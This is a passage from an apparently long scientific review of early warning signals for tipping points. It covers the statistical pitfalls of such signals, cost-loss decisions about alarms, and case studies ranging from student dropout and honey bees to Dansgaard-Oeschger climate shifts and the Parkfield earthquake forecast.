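Unreported failures have the same effect across a whole field. If 100 teams analyse records with no real signal, about five will find a significant rise by chance. If only those five publish, every published study will report a warning signal. This effect is hard to estimate in research on warning signals because unpublished analyses leave few traces. The bee study is an exception, with a published negative result and a comparison group.

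### False alarms renamed as other transitions

A warning with no specified event or deadline can hardly fail, because something will eventually change. A study of students who stopped using an online mathematics programme illustrates the problem. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.67 million answers from 9,401 students in Germany and the Netherlands. They calculated six indicators from each student's scores and counted a warning when an indicator stayed more than two standard deviations from its earlier average for at least two successive points. They found warnings for 88.2% of the students and concluded that critical slowing down precedes dropping out.

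All 9,401 students had dropped out, so 88.2% is the probability of a signal given a dropout. Without data on students who completed their practice, we can't calculate how often the indicators would have given a warning for them too. That rate may well be high, because any of six indicators could give a warning over an average of 178 problems per student. Two of the indicators were the same measurement, because the return rate was defined as 1 minus the autocorrelation. Both gave warnings for 51.7% of students, but they were counted as separate evidence.

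Saqr and colleagues also treated the timing of the warnings as a sign of slowing down, since 77.7% came in the second half of a student's record and almost none in the first quarter. But the calculation used a window of 50 problems, more than a quarter of an average record. If no warnings were possible before problem 50 and they were spread evenly after that, about 70% would fall in the second half. The last quarter also had slightly fewer warnings than the third, although a system approaching a tipping point should produce the most at the end.

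For 14.5% of the students, all warnings came in the first half of the record. Saqr and colleagues write that these students did not drop out afterwards, which contradicts their description of the data. To check whether the warnings were false alarms, they compared average scores before and after them. Scores rose in 58.9% of the 1,021 cases and fell in the rest. The researchers counted changes in either direction as transitions, so a warning meant to predict dropping out was counted as correct even when a student improved, and they concluded that most of these early warnings were not false alarms.

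The threshold for a major change was also easy to reach. Students' scores were measured relative to each problem's average, so typical scores were close to zero, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as a 200% change. In 77.8% of the cases the score changed by at least 25%, but only 298 of the 1,021 changes (29.2%) were statistically significant. That is more than the 5% expected by chance if successive scores are independent, but scores that drift over time would also produce many significant differences. Splitting the same records at random points would have shown how many to expect without any warning.

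The study also explained the 11.8% of students who dropped out without a warning by suggesting that a sudden event, such as moving house, may have left no time for one. Each explanation is plausible for some students, but together they mean that no result would count against the method.

In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no timescale. They propose that forecasters predict whether a system will tip within a fixed period. A warning that a student would stop within the next 30 problems would have been wrong if the student solved 100 more, however much the scores changed.

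### Which remedy removes which bias

| Source of bias | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only systems that tipped | Add comparable systems that did not tip | Chance collapses still stand out from the rest |
| Escape path in the record | Compare with simulated chance collapses, cut in the same way | The simulation may be unrealistic |
| Settings chosen afterwards | Fix them in advance, or repeat the search on every surrogate | The fixed settings may be poor |
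| Unreported failures | Register each test in advance and publish every result | Older studies remain a biased sample |
| Renamed false alarms | Define the event and the deadline in advance | The deadline may not suit the system |

Comparison groups are the most familiar of these remedies, but they do not remove the escape-path bias. Boettiger and Hastings had a comparison group, and the bias was the difference between that group and the collapsed runs. A researcher who had the same data but did not know the model could have concluded that the indicators detect an approaching bifurcation. Testing that conclusion would require comparing the records with collapses known to have happened by chance.

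Experiments can remove both biases, because researchers control the conditions and keep every replicate, including those that do not tip. *Early warning signals* counts laboratory studies of yeast and cyanobacteria among the best demonstrations that the signals can be reliable. In the yeast study, researchers reduced populations to densities near a known bifurcation and found the expected rise in variance and autocorrelation. These results show that the signals work when the mechanism is known and data are plentiful, but recognising an unknown mechanism from a single historical record is much harder.

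Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent is a prospective test, in which researchers fix the predictions and the scoring rules before they know the outcomes. They then can't adjust the settings or redefine the event to fit the outcomes, and if they follow every system to the end of the test, they also avoid selecting systems because they collapsed. They still need to check whether the forecasts do better than chance, as epilepsy researchers do by comparing their results with those for randomised seizure times. Prospective tests are practical for seizures, which some patients have every week, but a test on the collapse of an ice sheet could take centuries.

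## When a warning signal is good enough to act on

A prospective test records whether each period had an alarm and whether it had an event. Sensitivity is the share of events that an alarm preceded. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without an event in which an alarm went off. Someone who has just received an alarm needs a third figure, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of periods that have an event.

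### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose a signal goes off in 80% of periods with an event and 10% of quiet periods, and an event occurs in 1% of all periods. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 have an event, and the signal goes off in 80 of them. It also goes off in 990 of the 9,900 quiet periods. Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms, or about 7.5%, are correct.

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of an event from 1% to 7.5%. When there is no alarm, the probability falls to 20 in 8,930, or 0.22%. With the same signal, 47% of alarms would be correct if the base rate were 10%, but fewer than 1% would be correct if it were 0.1%.

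Overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. This signal is right in 89.9% of periods, while a forecaster who never gave an alarm would be right in 99%.

### Choosing the threshold

Most indicators are numbers, such as Kendall's tau, and someone has to choose the threshold above which they trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more events but gives more false alarms. A receiver-operating curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. For a useless indicator the two are always equal, which gives a diagonal line. The area under the curve (AUC) is the 0.5-to-1 scale used in earlier sections. It equals the probability that the indicator is higher before a randomly chosen event than in a randomly chosen quiet period.

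The table shows three thresholds for one indicator, assuming its values follow bell curves of equal width before events and in quiet periods. The AUC is 0.93 and the base rate is 1%.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 30% | 3% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| High | 42% | 1% | 30% |

The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a high value does not mean that most alarms are correct.

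### Weighing the cost of protection against the loss

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L. Doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event, so protection is worthwhile when p exceeds C/L. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits this cost-loss model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). In an example from *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act when the forecast probability is above 10%.

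The next table applies the rule to the 7.5% signal over 10,000 periods, with a loss of 100 for each unprotected event.

| Cost of protection per period | Never protect | Always protect | Protect after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,107 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 4,140 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 23,400 |

If protection costs 2, following the signal saves more than half of the expected loss, although over 92% of its alarms are false. If protection costs 20, following the signal is worse than ignoring it. If protection costs 0.1, it is worthwhile even without an alarm. The signal is useful only if the cost of protection divided by the loss (C/L) is between 0.22%, the probability of an event without an alarm, and 7.5%, the probability with one.

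According to *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023), a forecast is worth most to users whose cost-loss ratio (C/L) equals the base rate, which is 1% here. For these users, never protecting and always protecting cost the same, so information helps them most. The signal saves them 70% as much as a perfect forecast would, a share equal to its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate.

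A user whose protection is expensive may still benefit from the same indicator with a higher threshold. If protection costs 20, the high threshold from the earlier table reduces the total to 8,620, because 30% of its alarms are correct. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* found a similar difference in some southern European cities, where the more sensitive forecasting system suited users whose protection was cheap relative to the possible loss.

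The rule requires a probability, and neither rising variance nor Kendall's tau provides one. Rietkerk and colleagues add that the usual signals don't measure the distance to a tipping point. Their co-author Vanessa Skiba recommended in a press release from AWI, a German polar research institute, that researchers combine the signal with a prior estimate of the probability of tipping and allow for other causes of the signal. This is the base-rate calculation again, but for a climate system that no one has observed tipping, the prior must come from models or the distant past.

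In *Balancing the Risk of Tipping*, Diekert, Heyen and colleagues (2024) describe an early warning system as an indicator plus a trigger value. They note that warning signals have not yet been applied directly in management.

### Lead time

A correct alarm has no value if it comes too late for protection. In the example, when protection costs 5, following the signal costs 7,350 if all 80 correct alarms come in time, but 11,350 if half of them come too late. Doing nothing costs 10,000. Sensitivity should therefore count only the events for which the warning left enough time to act.

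Road icing shows the trade-offs among lead time, sensitivity and false alarms. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, studied 2,427 icing events at South Korean road weather stations. The road surface was at or below freezing 27.2% of the time, but ice was present in only 1.5% of the minutes at or below freezing. The base rate in their forecasting test was 0.88%.

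Their forecasting model used the current temperature and humidity, the last hour's temperature change and a running record of recent cold, frost conditions and thawing. It predicted icing within the next six hours with an AUC of 0.86.

| Setting for the six-hour forecast | Icing events detected | Median lead time | False alarms per station per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 80% | 246 minutes | 3.57 |
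| Higher threshold | 70% | 229 minutes | 2.14 |
| Two alarms in a row required | 55% | 208 minutes | 1.47 |
| Weather data from the surrounding area added | 80% | 203 minutes | 1.17 |

Each station had an icing event about every 14 days on average, so the first setting produced roughly 50 false alarms per event, though several may have come from the same cold night. Adding data from the surrounding area removed two thirds of the false alarms without lowering sensitivity, but it shortened the lead time by 43 minutes. None of the other changes in the table did this.

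Trends in variance and autocorrelation over the 12 hours before icing contributed almost nothing to the prediction. Their AUCs were 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, and the result was nearly the same for 3,091 events at 127 other stations. Yi and Seo concluded that the weather probably pushes the road into icing conditions without a gradual loss of stability. Icing can still be predicted to a useful degree from the conditions that cause it.

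### What a record of a given length can distinguish

A null result can also mean that the method was too weak to detect a real signal. Yi and Seo checked for this by running their analysis on artificial series in which recovery slowed. When autocorrelation rose by 0.045 over 12 hours, the AUCs were 0.62 for variance and 0.64 for autocorrelation. When it rose by 0.01, the AUCs were about the same as for series with no change, so their null result does not rule out very weak slowing.

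Boettiger and Hastings proposed a general version of this check in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*. They fitted two models to a record, one of a stable system and one of a system steadily approaching a saddle-node bifurcation. They simulated 500 series from each fitted model, each with as many measurements as the original record, and tested how well an indicator distinguished the two groups. The overlap between the indicator's values in the two groups shows how often an analyst with that much data would miss a real approach or give a false alarm.

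They applied the procedure to a simulated population heading for collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation. The table compares the trend in variance with a likelihood test, which measures how much better the second model fits than the first.

| Record | Measurements | Approaches detected by variance, at 5% false alarms | Approaches detected by likelihood test, at 5% false alarms |
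|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, variance was about as likely to give an alarm in a stable system as in one approaching a bifurcation, so an alarm barely changes the probability of a transition, whatever the base rate. In the ice-core case, using variance to detect 90% of the simulated approaches to a bifurcation would mean accepting false alarms in 93% of the stable series. Variance in the actual ice-core record rose with a tau of 0.93, which would look like strong evidence without this comparison.

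When set to detect 90% of approaching transitions in the simulated population, the likelihood test had a higher false-alarm rate (55%) than variance (49%). Its perfect score on the ice core shows that 121 measurements are enough to distinguish the two fitted models, but it doesn't show that either model describes the real climate. Boettiger and Hastings call their results a best case because the simulated systems satisfy the assumptions behind the indicators.

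They also object to the habit of fixing the false alarm rate at 5% and accepting whatever sensitivity results. Doing so treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe, when the weight given to each error should depend on its consequences.

### Three requirements tested on honey bees

An indicator can rise as theory predicts and still be useless to a beekeeper. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (November 2026) therefore examined whether colonies can undergo a transition that involves critical slowing down, whether realistic data would reveal the slowing, and whether the signal would predict which colonies collapse.

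Three published colony models met the first requirement, because recovery slows as the death rate of foraging bees rises towards a transcritical bifurcation.

To test the second, the researchers simulated one of these models at ten death rates, from 0.25 to 0.35 per day. The recovery time lengthens only from about 13 to 18 days, so the change is hard to see among random fluctuations. With a year of data at each death rate, they found no lasting significant trend in variance or autocorrelation, however often they sampled. The trends became significant only with about 1,600 days of data at each rate. Real colonies go through several seasons in that time, and their death rate would not stay constant.

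For the third requirement, they used the temperature records from the ten Italian hives, which ran from August to November 2018. The infested and treated groups stood four kilometres apart, so they had similar weather but exchanged few mites. Observers also estimated the number of bees about once a month.

The indicators of slowing down separated infested hives from treated ones no better than guessing. Even the best indicator, falling average temperature, did not raise alarms much earlier in the infested hives. With the 20-minute data, the median alarm date was 20 September for infested hives and 23 September for treated ones. The lead time before collapse is unknown because nobody recorded exactly when the colonies died.

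Several things may have weakened the signals. The temperature sometimes stayed stable while the number of bees fell, and its fluctuations were strongly correlated over time. Some sudden changes in the indicators coincided with work on the sensors. The paper's results describe the whole infested group as collapsing, but its methods section says that one of the five colonies did not. With so few hives, reclassifying one colony could noticeably change the scores.

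The researchers still think an imperfect alert a month in advance could have some value if it leads to preventive action. Under the cost-loss rule, the probability of collapse would at least have to differ between times with and without an alarm, and there was little evidence of this for the indicators of slowing down.

### Fewer false alarms by comparing models

Variance can rise steadily for many harmless reasons, but near a bifurcation it should rise ever faster. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, uses this difference to reduce false alarms. The method, called TIPMOC, fits two formulas to the variance V as the outside condition u changes:

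V = a(u* − u)^(−γ) + b

V = αu + β

TIPMOC fits both a curve and a straight line to the variance, and compares the fits after each new measurement. The curve goes to infinity at the estimated bifurcation u\*, and its exponent γ is, in theory, 1/2 for a saddle-node bifurcation and 1 for a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation. The comparison uses a score that penalises the curve for its extra parameters. TIPMOC gives an alarm when the curve scores better than the line by at least 10 points three times in a row.

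Masuda tested this on simulated systems, with 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of u. TIPMOC detected the approaching bifurcation in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the system. It gave no false alarms in 100 runs in which only the noise grew stronger, although the average tau in those runs, 0.87, was higher than in any system that did approach a bifurcation. It also gave none in 100 runs of the grazing model in which vegetation thins out gradually.

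Zero false alarms in 200 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, with perfect sensitivity and a base rate of 1%, about 40% of alarms would be correct, far better than 7.5%. But this estimate applies only to harmless changes like the two Masuda tested. In one of these, the variance rose linearly, which is the alternative TIPMOC is built to recognise, so noise that grew at an accelerating rate would be a harder test.

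TIPMOC also detected 96% of approaches to a transcritical bifurcation, where the vegetation declines smoothly to zero. These alarms are correct if the user wants to know about any bifurcation, but false if the user is worried about a sudden jump.

Its estimates of the bifurcation point are less reliable. In the standard test the true value was 3.08, and the estimates averaged 3.01 with a standard deviation of 0.30. When disturbances lasted longer and u changed in uneven steps, the standard deviation rose to 3.86. When an alarm came early, the estimated bifurcation point also tended to be too close. Masuda did not apply the method to real data because there is little experimental evidence so far that variance near tipping points follows the predicted curve.

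### Protection without prediction

Some systems may never give a usable warning signal. The usual signals work only when a system's response time is much shorter than the period over which conditions change. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) compared the response times of parts of the climate with a 50-year period of warming in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals*. By their rough estimates, the response time is 0.3 to 6 times as long as the warming period for the Atlantic overturning circulation and 20 to 300 times as long for the Greenland ice sheet.

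The cost-loss rule also works without a signal, using the average risk, or base rate, as the probability. If an event occurs in 1% of periods and protection costs less than 1% of the loss, continuous protection is worthwhile. The treated hives in the bee study were protected in this way. All five survived, and nobody had to predict which would otherwise have collapsed.

**Systems that may tip need a safety margin.** Planetary boundaries are proposed limits on human pressure on the Earth. *Tipping points toward sustainability* describes how researchers set them conservatively, outside the zone where they think a tipping point may lie. A margin also helps against chance escapes, which become much more likely well before the bifurcation, as in the tilted double-well model. Systems prone to rate-induced tipping also need a limit on the speed of change.

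Limiting the damage from each event helps whether or not a warning comes. In the cost-loss example, halving that damage would reduce the cost of doing nothing from 10,000 to 5,000, which saves almost as much as the signal does when protection costs 2.

A faster response makes short warnings usable and can limit the damage after a shift has begun. It depends on preparation and on noticing the change quickly. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* describes coastal plans that combine near-term measures with monitoring and keep long-term options open. The Dutch Delta Programme, for example, monitors sea-level projections, how often storm-surge barriers close, and how much sand the coast needs. Hive temperature may be more useful for detecting a decline than for predicting one. It becomes lower and more variable in declining colonies, so a beekeeper could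 use it to decide which hives to inspect first.

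## Dansgaard-Oeschger climate shifts: a disputed case

During the last glacial period, from about 110,000 to 12,000 years ago, Greenland repeatedly warmed by 5 to 16.5°C within a few decades. After each warming, it cooled gradually over centuries or millennia, often with a sudden drop at the end. These Dansgaard-Oeschger events are named after the ice-core researchers Willi Dansgaard and Hans Oeschger. They affected the climate far beyond Greenland, and cave deposits record matching changes in the tropical monsoons.

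The best record of the events is the share of heavy oxygen (oxygen-18) in Greenland ice, which is higher in snow from warmer periods. It is an imperfect measure of temperature because it also depends on where the moisture came from and how much sea ice covered the North Atlantic. Most studies use a core from the North Greenland Ice Core Project (NGRIP), in which each five-centimetre sample covers about two and a half years. They usually examine 17 warmings from the past 60,000 years. Sixteen are Dansgaard-Oeschger events, numbered from youngest to oldest, and the other is the end of the Younger Dryas, the last cold spell before the present warm period.

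The Atlantic overturning circulation was probably weak in the cold phases and strong in the warm ones, but researchers disagree about whether these changes caused the shifts or responded to them, and about whether warning signals preceded the shifts. The dispute over warning signals matters because some researchers use the same signals to warn of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025), in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*, describe signals before past abrupt shifts as the only empirical evidence that similar signals may precede future climate tipping.

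### Must both indicators rise?

In 2008, Dakos and colleagues used rising autocorrelation as evidence of slowing recovery from disturbances before eight ancient climate shifts, including the most recent Dansgaard-Oeschger warming and the end of the Younger Dryas. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, objected that rising autocorrelation alone is not enough. In the standard model, the variance and the typical duration of a fluctuation are both proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the recovery rate, so they must rise together if the noise is constant. For autocorrelation to rise while variance stays flat, the noise would have to weaken exactly in step with the recovery rate, which they considered unlikely.

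Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) looked for a joint rise in variance and autocorrelation before 17 warmings in the NGRIP ice core and found no significant case. They concluded that chance fluctuations had caused the shifts, and that hoping to detect such shifts early in future might be wishful thinking. The waiting times between events also fit an exponential distribution, as expected for a memoryless process, in which the chance of an event doesn't depend on the time since the last one.

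Requiring both variance and autocorrelation to increase guards against some false alarms, but it also makes real signals easier to miss. In Ditlevsen and Johnsen's own simulation of an approaching bifurcation, the increase in autocorrelation was much harder to distinguish from chance than the increase in variance. A single short cold phase might not contain enough data to detect both increases.

### Averaging the events

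Combining the events is one way to deal with the shortage of data. Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, lined up events 2 to 16 at the moment of warming and averaged their indicators. Between 1,800 and 250 years before the average event, autocorrelation rose by about 0.19. Variance and a third measure of how slowly fluctuations fade also rose, though variance began to fall again about 700 years before the warming. Cimatoribus and colleagues estimated a probability of around 1% that such trends would arise by chance, but cautioned that their error estimates might be too small.

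In their view, strong noise can hide the signal before any one event, and theory predicts only the average behaviour. The climate might also have been close to a bifurcation before only some of the warmings, so that only those had a signal.

The weakness is how they cut the record. Each slice began 100 years after the previous warming or 2,900 years before the next, whichever was later. As a result, many slices contained a warm phase and the drop into the cold phase. Quick fluctuations are generally smaller in warm phases, so variance can rise along such a slice without any loss of stability in the cold state. Rypdal (2015), in *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials*, found that the standard analysis gives no significant average signal when the slices contain only cold phases.

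### Filtering out slow fluctuations

Rypdal left open the possibility that the ice-core record contained a warning signal. The record combines many processes, and perhaps only one of them, operating over decades, was losing stability. The slower processes could then hide its rising variance, so Rypdal subtracted a 100-year moving average from the record. This filter also discards most of the evidence about any process that takes centuries to recover.

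Rypdal tested for significance by comparing the data with surrogate records. To make these, he split the record of each cold phase into waves of different lengths, shifted each wave's peaks at random without changing its strength, and added the waves back together. The average rise in the size of quick fluctuations had a p-value of 0.04, or 0.005 with the Younger Dryas included. Rypdal still thought the warmings were partly random.

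In *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, Boers (2018) pointed out that a few events could dominate this average, and that stronger noise could explain a rise in variance without a rise in autocorrelation. Boers repeated the search with data at 5-year instead of 20-year steps, again removing fluctuations lasting more than a century. Variance rose significantly before 12 of the 17 warmings, autocorrelation before 7, and both before 6. The signals were clearest in fluctuations lasting 10 to 50 years. Boers took this as confirmation that a fast part of the climate system, probably sea ice, had approached a bifurcation.

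Boers also placed 17 event dates at random in the record 10,000 times to see how many signals chance would produce. The thresholds for significance were 9 events for variance, 7 for autocorrelation and 5 for both, so all three results passed. If each test gave a false positive 5% of the time, as intended, four or more false positives among 17 events would occur in less than 1% of cases. The threshold of nine for variance suggests that roughly 30% of the tests at random dates were positive. Some of the random intervals probably included a switch between warm and cold, which could account for part of the excess. Boers acknowledged that a forecast based on these signals would produce many false positives and that the signals had little predictive power.

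### A stricter test and more ice cores

Seven years later, Boers and Rypdal joined Clara Hummel in re-examining their own results. The most important change was to the significance test. Boers had calculated each indicator, removed its trend and then randomised the indicator curve. Hummel and colleagues instead randomised the oxygen data within each cold phase and recalculated the indicators from every artificial record, so that the sliding windows and short cold phases affected the real and artificial records in the same way. They also made smaller changes to the filtering and the choice of windows.

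| Indicator | Events with a signal, Boers's method rerun | With the new test | With all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Autocorrelation | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The rerun gives 11 events for variance instead of 12 because the original count contained an error. Under the new test, four events are enough for a significant result with one indicator, and one event is enough for both together. The results for variance and for both indicators together are therefore still significant, but the result for autocorrelation is not. The joint result depends entirely on event 12, and chance would produce at least one joint signal among 17 events about 4% of the time. A direct estimate of the recovery rate also fell significantly only before event 12.

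If the signals came from the climate of the whole region, other ice cores should contain them too. Hummel and colleagues compared six series from four drilling sites, with measurements spaced 5, 10 or 20 years apart depending on the series. No event had a significant signal in the same indicator in all six. Events 1, 6 and 12 came closest, with rising variability in the more finely sampled series from NGRIP and from NEEM, a site further north-west. The other two cores, GRIP and GISP2, were drilled only 28 kilometres apart, but autocorrelation rose significantly before four events in GISP2 and before none in GRIP.

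These disagreements do not prove that the signals are false. Measurements every 20 years may be too coarse for a process that operates over decades. Different laboratories analysed GRIP and GISP2, and the GISP2 series had gaps that the researchers filled with random values. Snowfall also differs between sites, and where it is low, disturbance of the settled snow can dominate the fastest fluctuations. Hummel and colleagues concluded that their results could neither confirm nor reject a bifurcation, and that they did not favour any particular type of tipping.

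### Recovery after volcanic eruptions

All these studies infer recovery from ordinary fluctuations. In *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, Lohmann (2025) measured recovery after known disturbances, in this case large volcanic eruptions, which cool the climate for a few years and leave sulphate in the ice. The NGRIP ice core contains traces of 780 large eruptions between 60,000 and 11,700 years ago, 526 of them in stable cold phases and 220 in stable warm ones.

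One eruption is of little use, because eruptions differ and other variation in the climate obscures the response. Averaging over 180 eruptions shrinks unrelated variation by a factor of about 13. Lohmann divided every phase into three equal parts, pooled the eruptions from corresponding parts and compared the average responses in eight measurements, including oxygen, dust, sodium and the thickness of the annual layers. This assumes that a phase of 300 years and one of 3,000 years pass through the same stages. The average sulphate peak was the same size in each part, so the disturbances were probably comparable.

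In cold phases, the response was the same in all three parts for all eight measurements, so recovery did not slow before the warmings. In warm phases, the oxygen, dust and sodium responses were stronger in the last third and seemed to last about two years longer. Critical slowing down before the coolings would produce this pattern. But the last third contained only 74 eruptions, and the averages were still too noisy to measure the duration reliably.

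Lohmann also compared these results with the usual indicators. Variance rose in all eight measurements before warmings and in seven before coolings, although the rise in oxygen before coolings was not significant. Part of the rise before warmings is an artefact, because snowfall tended to increase during cold phases and thicker layers preserve quick fluctuations better. This could raise the variance by up to 8%. Snowfall declined in warm phases, which should have lowered the variance by up to 22% in some measurements, so the observed rise before coolings is more convincing.

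The two methods often disagreed about individual measurements. Dust recovered more slowly before coolings but was the one measurement whose variance did not rise. Several others had rising variance but no change in recovery speed. Some measurements may barely reflect the slow direction, or their rising variance may have another cause.

### A Bayesian analysis

The standard model has a single recovery rate, so correlations fade exponentially. In many climate records they fade much more slowly, because some processes respond within years and others over centuries. In *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series*, Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue (2026) used a model with this slower fading, known as long memory. They let the strength of the memory and the variance change independently during each cold phase, then calculated the probability that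 the memory had become stronger.

That probability stayed below their 95% threshold in all 17 cold phases. The highest was 90%.

Two earlier Bayesian studies, one led by Myrvoll-Nilsen, had found rising autocorrelation in five of the cold phases. Their models assumed constant noise, so stronger noise could look like slower recovery. When Sørbye and colleagues let the variance change separately in one of these models, the five detections disappeared. They got one new detection, in a cold phase with only 70 measurements, and dismissed it as spurious.

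But their own method can easily miss a real change. In simulations, it detected 29% of increases in memory with 200 measurements, 53% with 500 and 67% with 1,000, although many of the simulated increases were small. Thirteen of the 17 cold phases have fewer than 500 measurements.

### Why missing signals do not prove that noise was the cause

The case for noise is that a bifurcation should produce slower recovery before the warmings, and nobody has found this consistently. The argument works only if the available records would have revealed the slowing. Simulations by Sørbye and colleagues suggest that many of the cold phases are too short for that. The slowing may also have been in a variable that the ice does not record well, as in a silent bifurcation.

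Lohmann's null result is harder to attribute to short records, because it pools hundreds of eruptions and eight measurements, but it has other possible explanations. Some eruptions may themselves have triggered warmings, pushing the climate out of a weakened cold state before the slowing became visible. The warmings may have been rate-induced. Or the cycle may be a self-sustained oscillation, with the climate slowly building up to each jump without any outside change. Lohmann cites evidence that the warmings were predictable well in advance, which would rule out noise as the only cause.

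Researchers disagree about whether an oscillation would produce early warning signals. Cimatoribus and colleagues expected no signals because their simulated oscillations showed none. Lohmann points out that each jump can also count as a bifurcation in the fast part of the system, and that part should slow down before the jump.

Supporters of a bifurcation can still point to the variance in the finely sampled NGRIP series, which rose before more warmings than chance would explain, and to event 12, where several indicators agree. But without a matching rise in autocorrelation, stronger noise explains most of the events equally well. The newer EGRIP core adds to the doubt. Lohmann reports that Brashear and colleagues (2025) found that quick fluctuations in this core weakened before warmings.

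Noise remains a plausible explanation of the warmings. It fits both the waiting times and the constant response to eruptions, but neither observation rules out the alternatives.

### What this means for the Atlantic

Most of this research concerns sudden warmings, when the Atlantic circulation probably strengthened. A future collapse of the circulation would be more like the coolings, for which there is better evidence of critical slowing down. Besides Lohmann's volcanic result, Hummel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mitsui and Boers, in which oxygen and dust records from three Greenland ice cores showed robust warning signals before coolings. The comparison with a future collapse is loose, because the glacial climate was very different and the coolings were more gradual than the warmings.

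Even if a real signal preceded the coolings, a forecaster might not have been able to use it. Lohmann had to average over 22 cycles and 220 eruptions, while anyone monitoring the Atlantic today has one circulation and only a few large eruptions to study. Lohmann found no decisive confirmation that variance and autocorrelation, in variables chosen beforehand, reliably indicate future tipping points. The institutes behind the 2008 study also warned that humans are changing the climate too quickly to leave records long enough for judging the climate as a whole, though they thought the method might work for parts of it (Wageningen University and Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2008).

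Peter Ditlevsen co-wrote both the 2010 paper on wishful thinking and the 2023 forecast of an Atlantic collapse around 2057. The two are compatible, because the first attributes the ancient shifts to noise, while the second assumes that conditions are now pushing the circulation steadily towards a bifurcation. But on Ditlevsen and Johnsen's reading, the ancient warmings offer no evidence that the signals in the 2023 forecast precede a real collapse.

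Sørbye and colleagues did find a signal in the Atlantic, calculating a 99% probability that memory had strengthened in a reconstruction of North Atlantic surface temperatures from 1235 to 1931. The same method had found no clear signal before any of the 17 ancient warmings, so it has no past successes to support the Atlantic result. The reconstruction is also only indirect evidence about the circulation, and stronger memory in surface temperatures does not establish that a bifurcation is near.

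## Earthquake precursors and the Parkfield experiment

Earthquakes, unlike Dansgaard-Oeschger events, happen often enough for researchers to test forecasts of them. The best-known test began in 1985 at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Seismologists published a forecast, installed instruments around the fault and waited for a magnitude 6 earthquake.

### What a prediction has to specify

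According to Owen (2023), in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, a prediction has to get the time, place and magnitude right. If any of these is vague, some earthquake will probably fit the prediction. A prediction should also give a probability, so that people can weigh the cost of protection against the possible loss.

A short-term earthquake prediction covers hours to weeks, while a long-term hazard estimate covers years or decades and is useful for building codes and insurance. In 1988, for example, a working group put the chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield before 2018 at more than 90%. The earthquake came in 2004, but nobody could have used that estimate to decide when to take short-term precautions such as sleeping outdoors. The alerts that some phones receive go out after an earthquake has started, so they are not predictions.

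Short-term prediction is possible only if something detectable happens before the rupture. In laboratory experiments, the two sides of a fault always begin to slip slowly before they break loose. If real faults do the same on a large enough scale, instruments near the starting point could detect it. But a rupture may instead start at a single point and spread immediately, with no slow slip beforehand. The Parkfield experiment was meant to help decide between these two models.

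### The 1985 forecast

Northwest of Parkfield, the two sides of the fault creep past each other almost continuously, while to the southeast they are locked and move only in great earthquakes, most recently in 1857. The 20 to 25 km Parkfield section in between had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The last two were very similar, and each followed a magnitude 5.1 foreshock by 17 minutes. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, proposed that this section keeps producing the same "characteristic" earthquake.

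The intervals between the six earthquakes were about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a mean of 21.9. The 1934 earthquake came about ten years early, but the 1966 earthquake was back on schedule, 44 years after the one in 1922, or about twice the mean interval. Bakun and Lindh explained this with a model in which stress builds up at a constant rate and the fault must break when the stress reaches a fixed limit. In this model, an earthquake can never be late, but a nearby shock can trigger it early, as they thought a magnitude 5 foreshock had done in 1934.

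They numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6, left out the 1934 earthquake and fitted a straight line to the other five:

year = 21.7 × number + 1836.2

The line gives 1988.0 for the seventh earthquake, with a 95% margin of 5.2 years. The margin is small because the fit leaves out 1934, as the table shows.

| Calculation | Date of the next earthquake, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Line without 1934 (Bakun and Lindh) | 1988.0 ± 5.2 |
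| Same line with 1934 included | 1983.2 ± 16.6 |
| Mean and spread of all five intervals | 1988.4 ± 21.8 |

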